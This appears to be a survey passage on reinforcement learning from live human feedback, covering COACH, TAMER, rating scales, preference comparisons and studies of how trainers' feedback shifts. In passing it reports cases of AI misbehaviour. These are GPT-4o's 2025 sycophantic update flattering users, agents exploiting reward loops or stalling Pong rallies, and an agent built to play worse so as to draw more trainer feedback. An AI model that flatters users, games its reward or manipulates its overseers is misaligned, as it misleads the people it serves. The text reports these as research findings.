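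With three actions, an action's advantage can also change sign as the agent learns. An early version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues gives an example with a worst, a middling and a best action. If these are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent nearly always takes the worst, then V is close to 0 and the middling action has an advantage of about 0.5. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, V is close to 1 and the middling action has an advantage of about −0.5. The trainer would first praise the middling action as an improvement and later punish it as a mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do this deliberately, and also to reduce praise for behaviour the animal has adopted.

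### From the policy gradient to COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on the assumption that a trainer's numbers are estimates of the advantage. COACH uses the policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy directly instead of first learning a value for every action.

The policy has adjustable parameters, θ, which determine the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes action a in state s. Its performance, ρ, is the discounted return the agent can expect from the start. The policy gradient theorem gives the change in θ that raises ρ fastest:

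∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) · Q(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for how quickly a quantity changes with each parameter. The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted.

An agent can estimate this sum by acting and updating θ after each action. It takes some actions more often than others, so the program divides by π(s, a) to stop the common ones from counting too heavily:

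Δθ = α · Q(s, a) · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and α is the learning rate. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) does not change the average update, so the program can use the advantage in place of Q. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by the same total, and any number that is the same for every action in that state cancels out.

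In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, uses programmed rewards to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH gives the critic's job to the trainer. Her number, f, replaces the advantage:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose the policy keeps a score for each action and gives each a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The agent in the two-action example has p = 0.1 and α = 0.05. It takes the good action, and the trainer sends 0.9. For the good action's score, ∇π/π is 1 − p, or 0.9, so the score rises by 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.04. The bad action's score falls by the same amount, and p rises to about 0.108. At p = 0.9, the trainer would send only 0.1 for the good action, and each score would change by 0.0005.

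If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change. She can therefore stop praising a behaviour without the agent losing it, which she can't do with Q-learning.

### Delays and eligibility traces

Like TAMER, COACH has to allow for the trainer's delay, and its real-time version does so by looking back a fixed number of steps, d. Because a number may refer to a whole stretch of behaviour, the program also keeps an eligibility trace, e, a fading record of recent actions. At every step, the program does the following:

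1. It chooses an action according to the current probabilities and carries it out.
2. It adds up any numbers the trainer has just sent, which gives f.
3. It fades the trace and adds the action from d steps ago: e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).
4. It updates the policy: θ ← θ + α · f · e.

The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. With λ = 0, only one action gets credit. The program can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses among them by pressing different buttons.

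On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used d = 6, about 0.2 seconds. They set λ to 0.95 for rewards of +1 and −1, and to 0.9999 for a special reward of +4. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, so with λ = 0.95, an action one second older than the latest in the trace had about 21% of the latest action's weight. With λ = 0.9999, an action two minutes older had about 70%. Rewards of +1 and −1 therefore applied mainly to the most recent actions, while the +4 reward could apply to most of a session.

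Traces also change what the algorithm maximises. Each action receives credit for feedback on the actions after it, weighted by λ, λ² and so on, much as γ weights future rewards. If the trainer sends exact advantages, this extra credit makes no difference on average, because advantages average 0 under the current policy. At p = 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

A trainer with only +1 and −1 cannot send exact advantages. If she sends only their signs, her average feedback at p = 0.9 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a bad action can gain credit from the praise for good actions that follow it. This may explain why Wang warns that combining signs with traces can destabilise learning. In a pilot study, some trainers gave feedback often enough to make this a concern. Wang suggests at least two feedback channels, one with λ near 0 for frequent feedback and one with a larger λ for judging longer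 stretches of behaviour.

### What the convergence result requires

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. This requires the trainer's feedback to equal, on average, Q(s, a) minus some quantity that depends only on the state. Both Q and the advantage meet this condition, but they must be computed for the agent's current policy, which the trainer cannot see and has to estimate from what the agent does. The agent must also sample its actions from that policy. Bahrpeyma accordingly lists the result as local convergence, with no guarantee that the agent will find the best policy for some original task reward.

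Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that other kinds of feedback can make COACH choose the worse action. The policy gradient theorem discounts later states, but COACH's update does not. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Right is better if γ is below 0.6, but an algorithm that ignores γ goes left. A smaller λ would correct this decision, because λ also discounts later feedback, but it would not give states the weights that the theorem requires.

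Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and keeps every action from that episode in the trace at full weight. They prove that it converges when the feedback is ordinary rewards, advantages, or labels of 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

The proof for labels assumes that an agent following the target policy collects 1 at every step forever, a limitation that matters for live training. But in the earlier two-square task, the rewards ended at the goal, so labels of 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back made looping worth more than finishing. An algorithm that maximises the sum of such labels can still end up in a positive circuit.

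### Tests with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another without entering the six cells on the direct route. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 5, and entering a forbidden cell gave −1. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback: those task rewards alone, extra rewards of +1 for every correct action, or exact advantages calculated from the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

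| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Learned poorly |
| +1 for correct actions | Fell into positive circuits | Did best | Did slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantages | Struggled for most of training | Failed throughout in 29% of runs | Did best |

With λ = 0.9, COACH also learned reasonable behaviour from the task rewards, though more slowly than Q-learning. It was therefore the only one of the three algorithms to handle every kind of feedback, but one kind required a different λ.

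The advantage test favoured COACH, because no person could calculate exact advantages from a policy she cannot see. The researchers also simplified TAMER by adding α × f to the prediction at each update. This produces a running total, whereas the original TAMER corrects its prediction towards the latest reward. This simplification matters less because Shah and colleagues used the original kind of update in 2021, and their TAMER also had difficulty with advantages.

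The two studies got different results with Q-learning. With right-or-wrong labels, it did well in Shah and colleagues' experiment on a ten-by-ten grid, but in the 2017 comparison it learned to avoid the goal. The difference may come from what happened to the rewards once the agent reached the goal.

Trainers do not respond to every move, so Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. TAMER failed to converge when it received feedback on fewer than 60% of steps. COACH performed about equally well at any frequency from 30% upwards. Q-learning did well with sparse feedback but worse as feedback became more frequent.

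### Five behaviours on a robot

In the 2017 robot test, one of the researchers used a games controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot could move forwards or backwards, turn either way, or stay still. The researcher taught it five behaviours: following a pink ball, hiding from the ball, approaching the ball when it was far away and retreating when it was near, moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including time to check that it worked.

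The trainer built the last two behaviours from simpler parts. For the back-and-forth behaviour, the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away when close, with no cylinder in sight, and then learned the same for the cylinder. When the trainer put out both objects, the robot drove from one to the other. For the cylinder task, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button when it arrived. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

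TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at these two. It tended to forget earlier behaviours while learning new ones, and it gave trainers no way to reward a long stretch of behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues traced some of the forgetting to praise. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

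A reward model can produce this result if it predicts, for example, a reward of 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is lower than predicted, so the update reduces that prediction, possibly to below 2. In COACH, by contrast, any positive number makes the action that receives it more likely.

In this demonstration, one expert trainer deliberately reduced praise for behaviour the robot had already learned. This kind of feedback suits COACH but causes problems for TAMER. The demonstration shows that COACH can work quickly on a real robot, but it provides little evidence of how well COACH would work with an untrained person.

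### Deep COACH and old feedback

The TurtleBot learned from hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that takes whole images as input. As in Deep TAMER, most of the network learned in advance to compress images from random play (10,000 here), and the trainer's feedback changed only two small layers at the end.

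Deep COACH stores feedback so that it can learn from each button press many times. A press of +1 or −1 closes a window of up to ten recent steps, which the program saves with that number. At every step it picks 16 saved windows at random, computes a trace for each and averages the resulting updates. It also keeps the probabilities of the actions fairly close together, so that a few button presses can change which action is most likely.

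Two of the researchers trained agents in Minecraft, in a ten-by-ten-cell room with a gold block in the middle. One task was to reach the block, and the other was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 button presses. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped often, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

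There were only five runs of the first task and three of the second, all by trainers who knew how the algorithms worked. Arumugam and colleagues present the results as a sign of what is possible and leave tests with ordinary users for later.

Replaying feedback is hard to reconcile with the idea behind COACH. If a trainer's number compares an action with the agent's policy at the time, it goes out of date when the policy improves. In the three-action example, the trainer would give the middling action +1 while the agent was still bad and −1 later. Replaying the stored +1 would encourage an action the trainer now wants to discourage.

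Deep COACH partly corrects for old data by weighting each stored action. The weight is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the middling action's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.05, its old praise counts for a sixth as much, but still counts as praise. The correction adjusts for how likely the agent is to take the action now and leaves the trainer's original judgement unchanged.

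Exact advantages would cause less trouble. In a single state, every old number would be wrong by the same amount, the change in V, and the errors would cancel on average if the agent had tried all the actions. Deep COACH stores only signs, so the errors don't cancel. The agent also always takes its most probable action, because random choices would confuse the trainer, so the store may hold many examples of one action and few of the others. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their correction requires random choices.

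Late in the patrol task, agents sometimes went back to cutting across the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues blame a few updates from stored feedback, and the agents usually recovered after a few more updates. The researchers did not test whether out-of-date judgements caused these lapses or whether the network had forgotten part of the task.

### How well the advantage describes people's feedback

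The 2017 user study only partly supports the advantage account. A dog that always begins with a step to the left is following its policy exactly, so that step has an advantage of 0, and a trainer giving advantages as feedback would leave the slider in the middle. People instead gave this dog an average of −18.3, the harshest feedback any of the three dogs received. The account predicts the harshest feedback for the dog whose behavior had got worse.

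People therefore seem to judge how good an action is as well as whether it is an improvement. Wang suggests that trainers may become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level, which would fit the steady dog's result but is not part of the advantage formula. This departure from the formula probably helps the learner. If feedback exactly matched the advantage, a dog that always took the alright route would get none and have no reason to change, while punishment pushes it to try something else.

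Evidence about the size of people's feedback is even weaker. The user study recorded a range of numbers but did not compare them with calculated advantages, and Deep COACH's trainers could send only +1 or −1. Wang accepts that the advantage is an imperfect model and that human feedback is richer and sometimes unpredictable.

Praise fades, as the account predicts, but it may not disappear. Deep COACH's trainers gave almost no feedback by the end of the patrol task, but they knew that the algorithm did not need it. In the longer of Ho and colleagues' dog-training studies, people with no such knowledge were still praising correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour. Session totals also fit the account poorly. If trainers' feedback matched advantages exactly, praise and punishment would roughly cancel out over a session, but almost all the TAMER trainers whose records Knox and Stone examined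 gave more praise than punishment.

COACH can tolerate some of these departures. With λ = 0, adding the same amount of praise to every action in a state doesn't change the average update. The trainer also doesn't have to judge improvement. If she always gives 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, however skilled the agent is, the good action still becomes more likely. COACH learned well from the simulated trainer that gave similar feedback by rewarding every correct action.

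Rewarding absolute quality becomes risky again when the trace is long. In the two-square task, a learner with λ = 0 learns to go to the goal from labels of 1 and 0. As λ approaches 1, each step away from the goal also gets credit for the praise the agent receives when it returns, so the agent may learn to keep retreating.

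## Inconsistent scales and changing standards

Policy-dependent feedback changes because the learner changes, but a trainer's ratings can also be inconsistent while the learner stays the same. Two people who think a move is equally good may rate it 7 and 5, and one person who sees the same move twice may rate it differently, either by accident or because her standards have changed. A reward model that predicts the numbers directly fits all these differences as if they came from the agent's behaviour.

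According to *PEBS* (2026), some people rating on a scale from 0 to 100 compress their scores into part of the range, some spread them out, and some start from a different baseline. A model trained on everyone's scores together fits an average that matches no actual rater.

### Rating the same clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how consistently each person rates the same behavior. They had 90 Mechanical Turk workers judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half marked each move good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. All of them watched 200 three-second clips and were not told that the second hundred repeated the first.

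| Feedback | What counted as agreement | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | The same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | The same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% |

Two ratings picked at random would fall within two points of each other only about 40% of the time, whereas random answers of good or bad would match half the time. The two-point tolerance therefore doesn't give the scale an advantage in this comparison, unless people bunched their ratings in a narrow range. The simpler method's poor result is more surprising, because people changed about one answer in four on a very easy task.

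People's standards also changed. Of the 45 people who used the scale, 41 changed their average rating by more than half a point between the two halves. Across both groups, 48 people became more generous and 26 became harsher, so the drift had no common direction. A typical person's ratings also differed significantly from those of 84% of the others on the scale, and from those of 58% with good-or-bad answers.

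Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH are designed to learn. With 45 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. Both groups took about half an hour, so the scale did not noticeably slow people down.

### STEADY

Yu and colleagues then wrote Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics (STEADY), a filter that works out where each person draws the line between good and bad:

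1. It splits the person's first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart.
3. If the rating could plausibly belong to either group, it swaps outliers, moving the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive one.
4. It gives the rating a weight, which is larger for ratings on the far side of their group's average and smaller for those between the two averages. The learning algorithm receives this weight with a plus or minus sign.

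Suppose a person's positive ratings so far are 7, 8 and 9, and her negative ones are 2, 3 and 4. Adding a new 6 to the positive group would leave the two averages 4.5 apart, compared with 4.25 if it were added to the negative group, so STEADY counts the 6 as praise. It would count a 6 as criticism from a more generous person whose positive ratings are 8, 9 and 10 and whose negative ones are 4, 5 and 6.

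To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored an average of 5.12 points more than agents trained on the same people's raw ratings minus 5, a shift that made low ratings negative. They also scored 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad answers, though those answers came from different people. Raw ratings therefore did about 0.9 points worse than good-or-bad answers, so the scale's extra detail helped only when STEADY corrected for how each person used it.

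STEADY keeps every rating in its groups, so if a trainer became much stricter late in a long session, her early ratings would still influence where it divides the groups. A simpler method, which compared each rating with the average of the latest 20, did worst of all, 6.07 points below STEADY, even though it should follow a changing standard more closely. This may be because some ratings must fall below the average even in a run of good moves.

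### Continuous ratings in GUIDE

GUIDE collects even finer ratings. Instead of pressing keys, the 50 trainers in Zhang and colleagues' study hovered the mouse pointer over a window, which sent a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The program used a fixed feedback delay of two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other two games, which the researchers had chosen in trials on themselves.

In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze it can only partly see. The game gives +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds. Hide-and-Seek uses the same rewards, but the agent must catch a fleeing opponent.

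GUIDE adds the trainer's number to the game's own reward and passes the total to DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with γ = 0.99. In the two maze games, this can't create positive circuits, which are loops that earn the agent net reward. Praise is at most 1, which only cancels the step penalty, so no loop can earn more than 0, while the treasure is still worth 10. In a task without such a penalty, praise could create positive circuits.

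For the first ten minutes, the trainer watches and gives ratings while a neural network learns by regression to predict each rating from the state and action, much as a TAMER reward model does. She then leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes.

GUIDE agents succeeded up to 30% more often in the maze games than DDPG agents without a trainer, and reached the same level in half the time. Those figures come from the 15 trainers who did best on six cognitive tests, including ones of reaction time and mental rotation. The average across all 50 trainers was lower but still well above DDPG alone. In Bowling the advantage was slight. Zhang and colleagues assessed the network that replaces the trainer by inspecting its predictions on new clips, which doesn't show how much the network contributed to the second ten minutes.

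### Turning nearby ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen suspected that this network was learning from feedback whose standards changed over time. They thought trainers first reward an agent for exploring at all, then come to expect it to head for its goal, so they praise wandering early and criticize it later.

Their evidence was the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which nearly identical clips got very different ratings. They found it by grouping similar clips with an image-recognition network, though the mismatch was less clear in Bowling. It is good evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of drift, because a careless trainer would produce much the same pattern.

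Pref-GUIDE therefore compares only the ten ratings within each five-second window, treating small differences as ties. The window slides forward by one rating at a time, so two neighbouring ratings meet in nine windows, while ratings nine places apart meet in only one. The reward model r learns to predict the results with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

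P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

This probability depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B), so it stays the same if a trainer becomes stricter and lowers both ratings by the same amount.

Suppose the agent in the maze either explores or stands still. Early on, when it rarely explores, the trainer gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.1 for standing still. Later, when the agent has improved and explores often, she gives −0.1 and −0.6 for the same behaviors.

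| | Exploring | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Early window | 1 clip at 0.6 | 9 clips at 0.1 |
| Later window | 9 clips at −0.1 | 1 clip at −0.6 |
| Average rating | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Comparisons won | 18 | 0 |

A model that predicts the ratings directly would learn that standing still is slightly better than exploring. Within each window, though, exploring is rated 0.5 higher than standing still in all nine comparisons, well above the tie margin of 0.1. The other 36 pairs in the window are ties.

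This works because the trainer preferred exploring throughout. If her order of preference had changed, the two windows would have contradicted each other. If the agent had only explored for five seconds, that window would have contained only ties.

Pref-GUIDE can also combine feedback from several trainers. It first trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on every pair of clips, and a model that rates the two about equally splits its vote. If 40 models choose clip A and 10 choose clip B, the label for that pair is 0.8. A final reward model learns from these labels. Every model has an equal vote, whereas the extension of Advise to several trainers estimates how reliable each trainer is.

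Ji and Chen tested both versions by continuing to train GUIDE's agents after the trainers had left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. Voting did best, and individual comparisons beat GUIDE's regression except in Find Treasure with all 50 trainers.

Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second windows and compared ratings from the whole session, which supports their claim that people are more consistent over short periods. It also dropped when they removed the tie margin. In Bowling, training one model on everybody's data worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the maze games, where people's judgements conflicted more.

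### Asking people to compare clips

Pref-GUIDE derives comparisons from ratings, but people can also give comparisons directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. People could choose the better clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and they usually answered within five seconds. The researchers used 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

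"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" avoided scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons, especially for simulated robots, though it gives no figures for this. It also tested whether comparisons help the learning algorithm, using a program that knew the true rewards in place of a person. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. The program's scores were perfectly consistent, so the test provides no evidence about human inconsistency.

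Agents trained on comparisons between clips still needed feedback during learning. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### What comparisons discard

A comparison records which clip is better, but not by how much or whether either is any good. It also leaves the overall level of reward undetermined. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every step does not change the predictions for clips of equal length, but in the earlier two-square task it made looping far more rewarding than finishing. Comparisons of such clips therefore cannot show whether an agent should try to end an episode. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour because they revealed information about the task, and this also avoided the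 problem.

Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much, which matters when a model must trade one improvement against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably identify the language model people like best from comparisons of answers alone. People may prefer a corrected fact in one answer and a better style in another, but their choices don't show which improvement matters more to them. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers, and models trained with this information did better on later tests.

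People comparing two options can also show how strongly they prefer one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider between two options instead of choosing one. The slider significantly improved learning, though people found choosing slightly easier.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a method they presented at a conference in 2024, went back to rating single clips, with a few classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The program predicts the total reward for each clip and rescales it to a number R between 0 and 1. If class i runs from boundary Bᵢ to boundary Bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability that the person chose that class is proportional to:

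e^( −k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) )

The number k reflects how consistently the person rates. A rating is most probable when R lies halfway between its two boundaries. With boundaries at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.65 has an 88% chance of being rated "ok".

The boundaries depend on how often the person has given each rating. If she has called 50 of 100 clips bad, 30 ok and 20 good, the program sorts the clips by R and places the boundaries after the 50th and the 80th. A harsher person would get different boundaries, so the method can adjust to how each person uses the scale. It does not adjust to changes during a session, because one set of boundaries applies to all the ratings so far. White and colleagues list inconsistency from tiredness as an unsolved problem.

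In one study, 20 people taught a simulated robot twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons, for 30 minutes each and in random order. Ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better, and people found them less demanding. They gave an average of 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, though each comparison involved two clips, so they got through more clips a minute when comparing. The ratings had only two classes, so the study doesn't show that ordinary people benefit from a finer scale. One of the researchers tried two to eight classes, and three to seven worked best.

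*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* drops the boundaries. Its method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and trains the model so that its ranking matches the person's. The classes can change during training. The scale can separate several grades of bad behaviour while the agent performs poorly, then merge them into one low class as better behaviour appears.

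Eight people tested R4 by rating recorded clips. They chose to use between 4 and 12 classes, and R4 still learned faster and better from their ratings than White and colleagues' method did. R4 also matched or beat three comparison-based methods on six tasks, but a program supplied the feedback for those tasks. The changing classes were part of that simulated test, so it is unclear how well they would follow a real person's standards.

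### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

Direct tests of ratings against comparisons differ on which works better, partly because they measure different things. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Several kinds did well, and the best one depended on the task. A program generated all the feedback, with random errors but no changes in rating standards to correct for.

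People seem to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgements both ways. The correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings, a modest advantage for comparisons. Annotators also used the five-point rating scale differently. One person gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Comparisons had a milder version of the same problem, since some people never called a tie and others called one for a quarter of the pairs.

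People may judge two things differently when they see them together. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment in which people scored language models' answers from 1 to 7, either singly or in pairs. The paired scores implied a different order from the single scores in 58% of 500 cases, perhaps because people paid attention to different qualities. Comparisons computed from single ratings, as in Pref-GUIDE, may therefore differ from those the same trainer would have made while viewing both clips together.

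A scoring interface can offer some of the benefits of comparison. The one in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows each new clip beside four that the person has already scored, and lets her revise the old scores. In a very small test, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button. This is a sensible way to deal with drift during scoring, but it would be hard to use while watching an agent live.

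None of these methods helps much when people stop paying attention. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One person was almost perfect for about the first 120 images, then got much worse. Each image had a correct label, so this was a loss of accuracy, whereas a trainer whose standards have changed may be judging as carefully as before.

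### Thumbs from the users of a language model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Unlike a live trainer, who judges one agent against one goal, ChatGPT's users rated separate conversations with no shared task or standard. They also could not watch the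 model learn from their ratings, so they could not correct it as a live trainer can when her feedback has the wrong effect. More consistent ratings would not have solved the problem if many users liked being agreed with. Comparisons might not have solved it either, because the update had also done well in OpenAI's trials with users, which typically include side-by-side preferences.

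## How the learner's behaviour changes the trainer's feedback

A live trainer sees what the agent does after each reward and responds to it. In Sophie's Kitchen, players sent more rewards per action as training went on, and Knox and Stone's trainers turned to punishment when their robots used a high γ. Researchers have tried to use this by changing what the agent does or displays to get more, or more useful, feedback from the same person.

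### Teaching an agent or judging a recording

Knox and colleagues first tested whether trainers behave differently when they know they are teaching. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent would learn from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups were actually training a TAMER agent. The researchers mainly expected the students who knew they were teaching to give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which would leave it with less to learn from. If so, designers might get better results by deceiving their trainers.

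The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A study that is too small can also produce this result, so the researchers compared how well "no difference" and a range of possible differences explained the data. "No difference" explained the data 4.67 times better for the frequency of feedback and 4.28 times better for final performance, which is moderate evidence that the trainer's role matters little.

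The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more. Students in this experiment had to press a key if the agent "made a good move" or a bad one. In the next experiment, a nearly identical group had to press it if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and they gave less feedback. The researchers changed the wording because the first students had responded so often that there was little room for an increase.

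### An agent that plays worse when feedback drops

In the second experiment, the agent was programmed to choose worse moves when its trainer responded less often. It estimated how often the trainer had responded recently, weighting each move five times as heavily as the one before it. If a trainer who had responded to every move skipped one, the estimate fell from 1 to 0.2. The lower the estimate, the more likely the agent was to choose a move that its reward model ranked low.

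Thirty people trained this agent, and 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent. Another 30 trained an agent whose lapses depended on the feedback record of someone in the first group, so it played badly about as often, but not in response to its own trainer's lack of feedback.

Knox and colleagues expected the agent that reacted to silence to receive the most feedback and learn best. But across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups, and the ordinary agents learned to play better than the agents in either other group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The deliberate bad moves did not directly lower the agents' scores, because the researchers tested every agent on the moves it ranked highest.

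Many agents never learned to play well, so their deliberate mistakes would have looked much like their normal play. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the trainers whose agents could clear more than ten lines a game. In this smaller group, the ten people whose agent reacted to silence now gave more feedback than the 16 with an ordinary agent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude that bad behaviour can increase feedback, which is a strong claim to base on so few people. The selection may also have produced the difference, since people who succeeded despite the bad moves may have been unusually attentive to begin with.

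The extra feedback did not make these agents play better. The researchers suggest that much of it concerned poor moves, so it taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, whereas the agent needed to learn to choose between the best few. A simple reward model may also predict good moves less accurately once it has to fit bad ones as well. Alternatively, the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. To find out which, the researchers proposed replacing all the trainers' feedback with labels from one fixed function. If the ordinary agents still learned better, the cause would be the choice of moves rather than the trainers' judgement.

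### Displaying uncertainty or past performance

An agent can also seek feedback without playing badly. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), people trained Tetris agents online for as long as they liked over seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and a control group saw no chart. The analysis covers 51 people.

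The program measured uncertainty by comparing the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. The bar was higher when those boards were less similar to the current one.

| Chart | Key presses, compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

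Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback. The differences in the agents' performance were large but not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), so there is only weak evidence that one chart helped and the other did harm. It is clearer that nearly five times as much feedback did not produce a noticeably better agent.

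Li and colleagues explain this with the maxim "you get what you measure". Trainers who were shown the number of lines cleared tried to increase it, while those who were shown the agent's uncertainty tried to reduce it. The uncertainty bar depended on where the trainer had given feedback, not what the feedback was, so pressing either key would lower it on similar boards. Trainers who saw this bar also gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with a hump in the middle, which the researchers thought would teach the agent little. Those who were more selective had better agents.

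A follow-up by Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, simulated trainers who press keys just to lower the uncertainty bar. The researchers took the records of trainers who had seen no chart and added random praise or punishment to some of the moves they had left unjudged. With random feedback on a quarter of these moves, the agents ended up with about the same performance and average uncertainty as those in the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 moves, random feedback on half of them matched the real group's uncertainty better, so people may have become more careless once the agent stopped improving. Careless feedback could therefore explain the result, but other kinds of poor feedback might fit equally well.

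### Looking and slowing down

Thomaz tried a less obtrusive signal in an online version of Sophie's Kitchen. Before each action, Sophie looked at each object involved in the actions with the highest estimates, for one second per object. If several actions had similar estimates, Sophie looked at several objects, and the player could then guide the choice as before.

Players matched their guidance to Sophie's uncertainty slightly better when they could see this gaze. The share of guidance they gave when Sophie had three or more equally good choices rose significantly, from 36% to 48%, and the share they gave when it had three or fewer fell significantly, from 85% to 79%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because both include moments with exactly three choices.) But Sophie also took longer when it looked at more objects, whereas its pauses were fixed in the version without gaze, so players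 may have given more guidance at uncertain moments partly because they had more time. According to Li and colleagues, the gaze reduced unnecessary guidance but did not make Sophie learn better.

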